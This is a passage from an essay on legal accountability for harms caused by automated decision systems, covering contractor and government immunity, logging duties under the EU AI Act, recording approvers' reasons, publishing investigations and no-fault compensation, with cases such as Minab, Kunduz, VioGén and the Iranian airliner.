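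The law itself also protects some companies from claims. Federal Medicare law blocked most of the claims in the nH Predict lawsuit against UnitedHealth. In 1988 the US Supreme Court largely protected military contractors from claims over a product's design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew of.

The families of people who died on the Iranian airliner sued the US government and the companies that built Aegis, the warship's combat system. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 1992 because the government is immune from claims over combat, and the court extended this protection to the companies. Later courts have disagreed about how far contractors can rely on this reasoning, but the ruling would be a serious obstacle for any parent from Minab who wanted to sue Palantir.

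### Records, investigations and compensation

Few of these rules do much for a victim who cannot find out what happened. An investigator needs a log of what the system showed the person who approved its advice: the recommendation, any warnings, the date of the underlying data and the software version. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the organisations using them to keep those logs for at least six months. Like the Act's oversight rules, these duties do not apply yet and will not cover armies. Unless other rules on patient records require longer, six months is also short for medicine, because a cancer that software missed may not appear for two years.

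A log shows what was on the screen but not why the person agreed, so approvers also need to record their reasons. Organisations often ask for reasons only from people who disagree with the system, as the Spanish police do with VioGén. This makes it easier to agree and leaves little evidence of whether anyone thought about the decision. Even one sentence, such as "current image shows two military trucks in the yard", would help a court to distinguish an honest mistake from a reckless one. It would also protect a careful officer from being blamed for errors in the database.

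Investigations are much more useful when their findings are public. After Kunduz, the Pentagon released a redacted report of about 3,000 pages. The Minab findings remain secret, so the public has to rely on second-hand accounts such as *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) by PressTV, the state broadcaster of the country that was attacked. Civil aviation is a better model, because accident investigators publish their findings to prevent further crashes and leave blame to the courts. The Spanish interior ministry could publish similar investigations into the cases of women whom VioGén rated at low risk, and insurers could do the same for patients whose stays they cut short.

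Victims can be compensated without a finding of fault. New Zealand pays patients injured by medical treatment without requiring them to prove negligence, though in exchange they largely give up the right to sue. Payments to civilians harmed by American forces in combat are discretionary. The military gave about $6,000 for each person killed in Kunduz. In 1996, after Iran had taken the case to an international court, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranians who had died on the airliner, or about $249,000 each, without admitting liability. The UN mission has called for full reparations for Minab, but the United States has not announced any. For the 157 dead, payments would total less than $1 million at the Kunduz rate and about $39 million at the airliner rate.
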